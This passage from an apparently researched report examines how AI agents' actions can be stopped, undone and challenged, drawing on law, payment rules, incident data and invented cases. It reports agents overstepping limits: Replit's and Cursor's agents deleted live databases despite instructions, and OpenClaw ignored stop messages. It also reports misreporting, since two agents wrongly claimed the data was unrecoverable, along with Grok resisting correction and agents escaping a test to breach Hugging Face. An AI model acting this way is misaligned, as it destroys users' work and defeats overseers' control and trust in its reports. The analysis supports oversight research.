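#### Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

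The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted. It uses "electronic agent" for any program that acts without a person reviewing each action, which includes both an online shop's ordering system and an AI agent. Section 10 allows an individual to escape the effect of an error under these conditions:

- The individual made the error while dealing with another person's electronic agent.
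- That electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly notified the other side.
- The individual took reasonable steps to return what they had received and had not benefited from it.

The section suits someone who types 11 instead of 1 into an online order form that has no confirmation page. Read literally, it does not apply to a mistake by the buyer's own agent, because the agent made the error, not the individual. A buyer could argue that an agent is only a tool, so its errors count as the buyer's own, just as its purchases do. A court might accept this argument, but the section's wording does not settle the question.

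Even then, most airline websites show the date and price before payment. If Ruth's agent clicked through that page, the airline gave it a chance to correct the error. The argument would be stronger against a merchant whose system accepts orders from agents with no review step. If Ruth's firm was the buyer, it would have a further problem, because this part of the section protects only individuals.

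If these conditions are not met, section 10 leaves the matter to the contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. Courts are generally reluctant to release a buyer from a one-sided mistake that the seller had no reason to notice.

#### New rules for payments by agents

Payment companies have begun to write rules for purchases by agents. According to TinyFish's summary, Visa's April 2026 rules require such purchases to follow criteria the cardholder has set, and order confirmations, with the cancellation policy, to stay on record for at least 120 days. If Ruth had set a limit of €300, the €340 ticket would clearly have broken it. Her instruction to "push the trip back a day" is much weaker evidence, because the dispute would be about what she meant.

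Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses digitally signed records as evidence of what a user authorised. A user who is present signs the specific purchase, while a user who is away signs instructions in advance. If Ruth had signed for a Tuesday ticket, her complaint would be harder to make because the record would show that she had approved the date. Signed instructions to travel on Thursday would help her show that the agent had disobeyed them. But neither record would by itself entitle her to a refund.

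In July 2026, the UK government began consulting on new payment rules. TinyFish reports that the consultation covers how consumer protection should adapt to payments by agents. For now, a UK user whose agent buys the wrong thing has to rely on the merchant's terms and the existing rules for refunds and disputes.

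## What happened in recorded incidents

Ruth and Omar are invented, and researchers designed most of the tests described so far. Reports of real incidents show how people have tried to stop harmful systems and what they recovered afterwards.

### How often anyone stopped the system

Perez examined the AI Incident Database, where a nonprofit has collected public reports of harm and near harm from AI systems since 2020. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

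In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez includes incidents in which the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days.

Of the 241 stops, 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. In the other 209, a company withdrew its product, a regulator or court ordered a halt, or a platform or cloud provider cut the system off. Two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it in 2025.

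### What was missing

No incident was coded as one in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, something needed to stop it was missing. Perez calls this gap legal if the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use, and technical if somebody would have had to build the means first.

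| Incidents | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The upper four rows and the lower three divide the same 632 incidents in different ways. An example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a score that US courts used for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented errors and racial bias. The courts could have made these decisions without it, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. An example of a technical gap is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The technology to detect that hazard in time did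 not yet exist.

Speed probably explains much of the pattern. A biased score does its harm over years, so someone with authority has time to switch it off, but a car can kill someone before anyone can react, so only a fast automatic cutoff would help.

The figures for agentic systems are a poor guide to agents like Ruth's. Perez defines a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. This definition includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 81 involved physical harm. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents.

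In the incidents with agentic systems, an unused stop was more common than a missing one. Somebody or something stopped the system in 38 of the 120 incidents, and the 35 in the table had no stop. That leaves 47 in which a stop was available but nobody used it.

#### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, which decided otherwise unresolved cases against the article's argument. Deciding them the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

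The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain. One rule automatically counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule for 331 of the 506 legal gaps. The finding about agentic systems depends less on this rule, but it relies on the models' judgements of how autonomous each system was, which often differed.

The database also contains only reported harms. If Omar stops a bad email in time, nobody is likely to report it, so the 80% figure cannot be the share of all harmful AI activity that goes unstopped. Some incidents enter the database late. *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry for a deleted inbox, was added almost four months after the event, too late for Perez's data. That incident and two others are documented in enough detail to reconstruct what the user could do.

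### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based software development platform. He had ordered a freeze on all code changes, but SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database, which held thousands of entries according to Tom's Hardware. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still run database commands. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had destroyed the data without permission.

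In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin attributed it to the rollback in his post.

The agent's claim also contradicted Replit's description of its rollback feature, which The Stack quotes as covering "any database changes". A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, and he promised Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider. Fortune reports that Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores an instruction.

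### An inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home and sent it messages from her phone. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same approach had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

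Her real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compresses earlier text when a long run fills that space. This is called compaction, and Yue concluded that it had removed her instruction to wait. She was less sure whether anything else had contributed, but she thought she might have missed an instruction telling the agent to be proactive when she tried to delete them all.

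Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show the agent's commands appearing in the chat, including one to move almost everything older than 15 February to the trash. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes.

Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that Yue lost more than 200 emails. The command in the screenshots moved messages to the trash, so she may have been able to retrieve them, but the published accounts do not mention whether she did.

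Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, but her phone gave her no reliable way to stop it. OpenClaw's harness recognised certain messages as stop commands, and commenters told her that a plain "stop" was one of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Her longer messages apparently went into the conversation as ordinary text. Within days, version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). "Stop don't do anything" is not on the list. A stop button would spare users from guessing the right words in a hurry.

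Afterwards the agent apologised, promised to get explicit approval in future and saved this as a rule in its memory file. The file survives compaction, but the model can still fail to follow it. An approval gate would have paused the deletions until someone approved them, regardless of what the model remembered.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the loss of its live database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when its credentials failed. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

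The agent searched for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database and the backups PocketOS could see. This took nine seconds, and Railway did not require confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version.

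The deletion would have been easy to undo if someone had made it through Railway's website. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the website kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the programming interface the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. In the meantime he restored a three-month-old backup. The incident also affected car rental companies and their customers, who had not given the agent a task. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

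Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that this took 30 minutes once Crane and the chief executive were in contact. Railway had kept separate copies in case of a disaster, but the deletion had made them look unavailable, so most of the delay came from finding out that a copy existed and getting it to Crane.

Other customers could not count on the same result. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Another customer, who had deleted data with a command inside the database, later asked for the same kind of recovery as Crane. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the PocketOS case was very different, because Railway's safeguards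 there applied to the deletion of a whole volume. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, which may have helped him.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Replit | OpenClaw | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user saw | The agent's admission that it had deleted the data | Deletion commands appearing in the chat | A database that was already gone |
| Attempt to stop it | A code freeze ordered beforehand | Three messages, then killing the processes | Rules against destructive commands set beforehand |
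| Time | Not reported | About three minutes of messages, then the run to the computer | Nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react |
| Loss | A live database with thousands of entries | More than 200 emails | The live database, including three months of bookings with no other usable backup |
| Recovery | The database, by rollback | Not reported | The database, two days later |
| Who restored it | Lemkin | Not reported | Railway |
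| What the agent wrote about recovery | That it was impossible, which was wrong | Nothing reported | That the deletion was "irreversible", which was wrong |

The mistaken statement by Replit's agent contradicted the platform's own description of rollback, while the one by Cursor's agent repeated Railway's documentation on deletions of this kind. A user should check with whoever stores the data before accepting that it is lost.

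All three users had told their agents not to take the action, but the agents were still able to take it. A faster stop command could have helped Yue, who was watching, but not Crane, who needed either a check before the deletion or a copy that the agent could not delete.

Three cases cannot show how often agents delete data, how often attempts to stop them succeed or how often the data is recovered. These cases became known because they were dramatic and the people involved posted about them. All three involved deletions, but a payment or a message may be harder to reverse. All three users worked in technology, and someone with less experience might not have known how to kill a process or which company to contact.

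The causes are uncertain too. Crane wrote that Railway's credentials could not be limited to particular tasks, but Railway says narrower credentials existed and were hard to find. Each had a reason to blame the other. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model generates such explanations after the mistake, and they are not a record of what caused it.

Sometimes the person who needs to stop an agent did not start it, a situation these cases do not cover. Perez describes one such case from July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own defences, but did not know whom to hold responsible until OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

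## Legal duties to stop and legal rights to challenge

Hugging Face could stop the intruding agents with its own defences. Most people who object to a company's agent have no such defences, so they depend on the company's legal duties and their own legal rights. In the EU, the best-known of these rights is Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to "a decision". When an agent takes a series of actions, it can be hard to tell which of them is the decision.

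In another invented case, Elena has fallen behind on her electricity bills and is paying off €480 at €40 a month. She has paid three instalments. Her fourth, in March, carries a mistyped reference number, so the company's records show it as missing. On 10 March the company's agent flags her account as likely to default. On 11 March it ends the payment plan, which makes the remaining €360 due at once. On 14 March it refers the debt to a collection agency, which adds a fee of €45. No employee takes part, and Elena first learns of this from the collection agency's letter on 18 March.

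### Which action is the decision?

Ending the payment plan fits Article 22 best because it changes when Elena has to pay, which is a legal effect, and the agent did it alone. The flag by itself changes nothing she would notice. The referral is harder to classify. The company could say it was only enforcing a debt already due, but a collection fee and a possible mark on her credit record are serious for someone in arrears.

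The flag might still count as a decision under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, where the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision because the lender drew strongly on it. That case involved two companies, but the same problem can arise inside one. Suppose the electricity company has an employee approve the end of each plan, and the employee agrees with the agent 98% of the time. The company could argue that a person made the decision. Elena could reply that the flag was the decision because it had already settled the outcome. She could also argue that the employee was not meaningfully involved, but the approval rate alone would not prove it. She would need to know what the employee looked at and for how long.

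A chain of minor actions is a harder case. Suppose the agent had instead moved Elena to a slightly more expensive tariff, cut her time to pay from 14 days to 7, charged a €5 late fee and asked for a €60 deposit. Each change might be too small to count as a significant effect, but together they could leave a poor household unable to heat its home. SCHUFA does not settle whether a court may add these effects together. The CJEU read "decision" broadly to avoid a gap in protection, and a company could open a similar gap by dividing one decision into several steps. But if the whole chain is the decision, it is unclear exactly when the company made it, when the customer could first object or what a reviewer should overturn.

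A reasonable compromise would be to look for the action that settles the outcome and to count its foreseeable consequences when judging how serious it is. Elena could then challenge the end of her plan as a decision that led to a collector's letter. She could also challenge the flag if the agent nearly always ends a plan after a flag. This reading would help her less with the four minor actions, because none of them causes the others.

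Article 22 may also not apply to any part of a chain. Ruth's client received an email asking to move a meeting, which has no legal effect and is far less serious than losing a loan. Many of the things agents do for people at work are similar.

#### What a successful challenge would have to reach

If Article 22 of the GDPR applies and the company relies on its contract with Elena, she can ask for a person to review the decision. Reinstating the plan would not be enough, because the collection agency would still have the debt. Elena could also dispute the record of a missed payment. Under Article 18, she could then require the company to restrict its use of that record while it checks the accuracy. Article 19 would normally require the company to tell everyone who received the record, including the agency, about the restriction.

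This resembles suspensive effect, but it has a large exception. An organisation may still use restricted data to pursue legal claims, and the agency could argue that collecting a debt qualifies. Elena also had to know about the record before she could dispute it, and the agent had finished by the time she found out.

### Guidance on agents from data protection authorities

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD)'s guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), covers organisations that use agents to process personal data, not people who use them at home. It treats an agent's degree of autonomy as the organisation's choice, including which actions the agent may take unsupervised. It also lists shifting all responsibility onto users or human supervisors as a separate threat.

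The AEPD notes that using an agent does not always involve a decision under Article 22. Its example is an agent that gathers news and sends employees summaries matching the interests they have declared. To judge whether an effect is significant enough, it draws on older EU guidelines, which ask whether a decision could:

- significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- have a prolonged or permanent impact
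- in the most extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them

Elena's case meets the first of these, and a bad credit record could meet the second.

For an agent's other actions, the AEPD relies on the general duty to manage risks to people's rights. It notes that an agent allowed to send emails can breach confidentiality even where Article 22 does not apply, and recommends designing certain actions to be reversible from the start. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the guidance, gives an example close to Ruth's. An employee asks an agent to reschedule every client meeting affected by a new travel policy, and the agent searches calendars and writes to clients with no human decision at any step. The duty to manage risk covers these actions, but it is a duty on the company to plan ahead, so it does not entitle a client to have a particular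 email corrected.

The AEPD also endorses a "rule of 2" from computer security as a minimum safeguard. Under this rule, an agent should not combine processing information from uncontrolled sources, accessing sensitive information and taking automatic actions without human supervision. The electricity company's agent would do all three if it read customers' emails, looked up their payment records and ended their plans. The company would then have to remove one of these abilities or put a person in charge of the actions. The rule mainly guards against outsiders who manipulate an agent through what it reads, so an agent that never opened emails could comply with it and still misread Elena's payment.

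The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the report is not formal guidance. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the ICO considers organisations fully responsible for how their agents use personal information. It also doubts that end users can always govern an agent, so suppliers may have to build in controls before they sell one. The ICO said it would update its guidance on automated decisions, and it is also developing a statutory code of practice on the subject.

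### The rules on automated decisions in December 2026

#### The European Union

Article 22 remains in force unamended. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the Commission's proposed change to it. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the prohibition but, like the April text, has a looser test for when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

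Elena could currently argue that the company did not need to end her plan automatically, because an employee could have looked at the missing payment first. That argument would fail under the looser test in the May draft. She would keep the right to have a person review the decision, but only after the agent had made it.

The European Parliament is still working out its position. Members presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026). By October they had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and the privacy of communications, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb. On 19 November a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions and others was still urging legislators not to weaken people's rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*,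 2026).

#### The United Kingdom

The UK has already relaxed its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation may generally automate a significant decision, but it must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. According to the law firm Bristows, a prohibition remains only for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

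Bristows warns that the remaining prohibition is broader than it looks, because people often volunteer sensitive details. If Elena had told a British company that she fell into arrears because of an illness, and its agent had used that information, the stricter rule would apply. Otherwise, the company could let the agent end her plan and would have to tell her that it had. That would be better than finding out from a collector, but the duty to tell her would not by itself delay the referral.

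#### California

California's regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who clicked "approve" without checking Elena's payments would not count as involved.

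The regulations count instalment payment plans as financial services, so ending a plan could fall within them if the company is large enough to be covered by the state's privacy law. Customers get a notice before the business uses the technology, and they have the right to opt out and to learn how it was used on them. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets customers appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

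Someone who opts out in advance can keep the agent from making the decision, which Article 22's right to contest does not do. Opting out midway is less useful because it may take effect too late. The business must stop using the technology on that person's data as soon as feasible, but it can take up to 15 business days, and Elena's agent went from flagging her account to referring her debt in four days.

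### Stopping duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and operate certain AI systems. Three of its provisions bear on stopping and challenging agents, but they cover only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which would not include Ruth's travel agent. Many systems are classified as high-risk because they are intended for uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring and credit scoring.

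Elena's agent is a borderline case. The annex covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, and flagging customers who are likely to default looks like such an evaluation. An agent that only checked whether a payment had arrived might not be covered. For electricity supply, the annex covers only safety components, such as software that helps keep the grid stable.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | What Elena could demand |
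|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The provider that develops the system | A way for human overseers to intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Nothing directly, because the stop button is for the company's overseers |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer, here the electricity company | Suspending use, and informing the provider and the authorities, if the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | No right to order a suspension, though she could complain to the authority |
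| Article 86 | The deployer | Explaining the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects someone | An explanation, if she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights |

Alongside the stop button, Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to override or reverse the system's output. Reversing an agent's output may not reverse its effects. An employee could change Elena's status from "ended" back to "active" with one click while the collection agency continued to write to her.

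The duty to suspend in Article 26(5) is broader than a stop button because it covers use of the system rather than a single run. It also leaves the decision to the company that benefits from the system. A company that has not looked for unmatched payments may see no reason to suspend use.

Article 86 would help Elena most if an employee had taken part in the decision. If the agent acted alone, the GDPR already entitles her to an explanation, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide one.

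#### When the provisions apply

All three were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced approval of a package to simplify the law. The agreement on the package extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to *Ireland's digital moment*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The electricity company therefore has another year before these articles require it to have a stop button or suspend a dangerous system.

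The date for Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter and appears to have applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed part. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 does not yet require any explanations.

### Four questions about a power to stop

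The AI Act requires a stop button but does not specify much of what has to happen around it. Perez argues that this is typical of laws on stopping AI, because they treat a stop as a device rather than an institutional practice. *The Law of Stop* divides that practice into four questions, which are easy to apply to Elena's case.

**What can be stopped?** Perez calls this the technical affordances. The company can stop its agent and withhold the next referral, but it cannot directly stop a letter that the collection agency has already printed.

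Stopping the agent requires authority. A customer service employee who believes Elena may be able to edit her account but not halt the agent, and the manager who can halt it has never heard of her.

A single bank receipt is enough to show that the agent was wrong about Elena, but showing that it is wrong about many customers would require a search of the company's unmatched payments.

Elena knows that she paid, and she is the only person who has noticed the error. If the company accepts only its own payment records as proof, she cannot trigger a stop.

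Perez compares four settings in which people stop a running system. On an escalator, the danger is visible and anyone may press the button. A process plant must shut down in a set order, because an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous. On a railway, stopping one train affects others. Agentic AI adds two difficulties: control is divided, and the system may work around the stop.

Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop across several organisations, what to preserve or when the system may run again. The United States has no federal law that sets out who may halt an AI system in operation, and the state laws on AI deal with reporting, assessment and disclosure instead. A count of instruments does not show how well any of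 them works, but it suggests that anyone hoping to stop an agent by legal means will usually have to rely on a law written for something else.

#### Who has to undo the effects

The power to stop an agent does not determine who must repair what it has done. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility, which includes reversing an agent's effects, as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It divides responsibility for managing them among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, because no single organisation can make an agent reliable and secure.

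That is a sensible way to divide technical work. The developer of the harness can build the undo function, and the electricity company can decide which actions need one. It is less useful to someone who wants a remedy, because each organisation can say that another is responsible. The Singapore Consensus is not law either, so Elena could not enforce it.

The GDPR is more helpful here because it places most duties on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used. In Elena's case, that is clearly the electricity company. Bristows notes that the controller can be much harder to identify when an agent chooses its own methods, and suggests that courts may find the developer and the deployer jointly responsible. People can exercise their data protection rights against any joint controller, so they would not have to work out which company caused the error. However,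 this would cover only Elena's rights over her data, and would not by itself require anyone to refund an airline ticket.

### Wrongful stops

Perez proposes wider powers to stop AI systems. Companies would have to maintain a working stop mechanism at every point where someone can halt an agentic system. Authorities could order emergency stops at the infrastructure level, such as in cloud computing, and would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. The proposal rests partly on Perez's incident data, in which harmful systems often kept running because nobody had the authority to stop them.

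A legal right to stop an agent could go unused if people do not recognise the danger or assume that someone else is dealing with it. A physical stop button can also go unused. A man died ten days after a fall in February 2026 at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, where his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used.

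Stopping an AI system without cause can also do harm, by cutting off people who depend on it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but published no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. It is hard to judge from outside whether the order was justified, but the withdrawal affected more people than the order required.

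The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on how much a stop would interrupt. Let *p* be the probability that an objection is correct, *H* the harm a stop would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the stop if the objection is wrong. Stopping is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{H + C}$$

Suppose that a wrongful referral would cost Elena €100 in fees and trouble, and that holding it for ten days would cost the company €2. The company should then hold the referral if there is even a 2% chance that she is right, so her word would be enough. Stopping the whole agent for a day would also delay refunds and the reconnection of customers who have paid. If that would cost €20,000, and a widespread fault would do €60,000 of harm in the same time, the company should stop the agent only if the chance of such a fault is at least 25%. One complaint would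 probably not meet that threshold, but fifty unmatched payments might.

This suggests giving affected people an easy way to pause what an agent is doing to them, while letting only staff or regulators with wider evidence order a full stop. Some debtors would use the pause only to delay payment, which would raise *C*, but the company could limit that by allowing one pause per debt. The larger obstacle is that some platforms can only halt every agent at once, so even a well-founded objection from one customer has to meet the higher threshold for a full stop.

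### Starting again

Restarting an agent after a stop can also cause problems. Suppose the electricity company discovers the problem with unmatched payments and halts its agent for five days. In that time, 200 referrals wait in the queue, and the agent does not collect instalments from other customers. If the company simply turns it back on, the agent may send all 200 referrals and then end the plans of the customers whose instalments it never collected.

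Article 26(5) requires a company to suspend a dangerous system but does not specify when it may resume. A useful rule for the electricity company would name the person who can authorise a restart and require evidence that the fault is gone. It would also require the agent to check every queued action against current records, and prevent the days of the stop from counting against customers. Someone would have to preserve the logs and the queue from the moment of the stop to make these checks possible.

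The withdrawal of Anthropic's models included some of these steps, although no law on stopping AI required them. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass the government had identified, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez considers this kind of conditional reopening almost entirely neglected by existing rules on stopping AI. The lack of a procedure for restarting an agent also discourages people from stopping it, because an employee who halts an agent for a good reason may be blamed for every day it stays off.

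## Challenges by people who did not start the agent

Elena has no way to halt the electricity company's agent, unlike an employee who has one but is afraid to use it. The client and the colleague affected by Ruth's agent have no way to halt it either. All three can only ask someone else to act, and to do that they need to know that an agent did something, on whose behalf it acted and where to complain.

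### What an outsider can see

Ruth can compare the log with what she remembers asking for. The client cannot tell from the email that an agent wrote it or that Ruth meant a different day, and the colleague received no message.

With a chatbot, the person affected is normally the one typing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that an agent can affect anyone who receives its emails, sees its posts or has an account it changes. A company whose agents use many tools may struggle to identify and notify all these people. Ruth's harness could have identified the client from the email address, but it could not have notified the colleague at 10:04 because the colleague had no stake in the room until 10:06.

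Computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever gives it a goal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that the law on people who act for others also protects the third parties they deal with. If a human agent does not disclose whom they represent, the third party can treat the agent as the other side of the deal. That is little help against an AI agent, which is not a legal person and has no money, so the third party needs the name of the person or company behind it.

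In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues analysed, individuals tended to get some remedy when they could trace a well-documented harm to an identifiable actor. Companies often disputed their link to the harm. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the decisions. A court rejected Workday's argument, but the case remained unresolved, partly because so many employers were involved.

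### Tracing an agent to its owner

The client can reply to Ruth, but some people cannot tell whose agent they are dealing with. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. The service's records of the requests do not identify the agent's owner. The company that hosts the agent's model has logs linked to a customer account, but cannot tell which of its many sessions is causing the trouble. Hugging Face had the same problem when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

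Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two sets of records with a planted marker, which they call a canary:

1. The victim reports the problem to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number in a support message, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. It asks model companies to search their logs for the marker in a short period around that time.
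4. A company that finds a match can warn the customer, suspend the account or identify the customer through legal process.

An owner who wanted to stay hidden could have a program reword everything before the model received it. This would destroy a reference number, so the marker used against such owners is a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. If each of five features appeared independently in a tenth of conversations, all five would appear together in one conversation in 100,000.

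Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection of simple markers when the owner is not trying to hide. They used computer-generated conversations, archived web pages and a purpose-built hacking agent, so results may differ in a model company's live logs. The method cannot trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately, or one that has finished its task and no longer reads anything.

#### Identifiers for agents

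Tracing would be easier if agents carried identification. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a unique ID for each running copy of an agent, cryptographically protected against forgery. The ID could also link subagents to the agent that created them. Existing identifiers are a poor substitute, because an access token usually works for one service and several users may share an internet address. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a hypothetical agent that malfunctions and spams several services. Each service can revoke its own token, but the agent can move on to new services, which could recognise it if it had a common ID.

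An agent's ID can keep its owner's identity hidden from most people, as a car's number plate does when access to the register is restricted. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and disclose it when somebody needs redress. They leave open who should be able to request it, and on what grounds. They also warn that attackers could steal IDs and that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers. A malicious owner may not use an ID unless services refuse agents without one.

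An ID would have shown Ruth's client that an agent sent the email, but not that the agent had misread the date.

### Seven stages from permission to challenge

Shi and DiFranzo ask whether an outsider could follow a single action through seven stages, from permission to challenge. The table applies their questions to the email.

| Stage | Question | Ruth's email to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and how far did the authority extend? | Ruth asked to move the trip, but did not mention emailing anyone |
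| Action | Which step had the consequence? | Sending the email |
| Trace | What evidence links the request to the effect, and who can see it? | The log, which Ruth can read but the client cannot |
| Approval gate | Where did the action wait for a decision? | Nowhere, although the mail system held it for 30 seconds |
| Validation | Who checked it, and using what evidence? | Nobody |
| Recovery | Who can repair the effect? | Ruth can send a correction, but the client has to move the other appointment back |
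| Contestation | Who can challenge it, who reviews the challenge and what remedy follows? | The client can reply to Ruth, but there is no procedure |

The stages have to work together, because a complete log does not help a client who cannot see it, and a complaints form is little use to someone who cannot identify the action they want to challenge.

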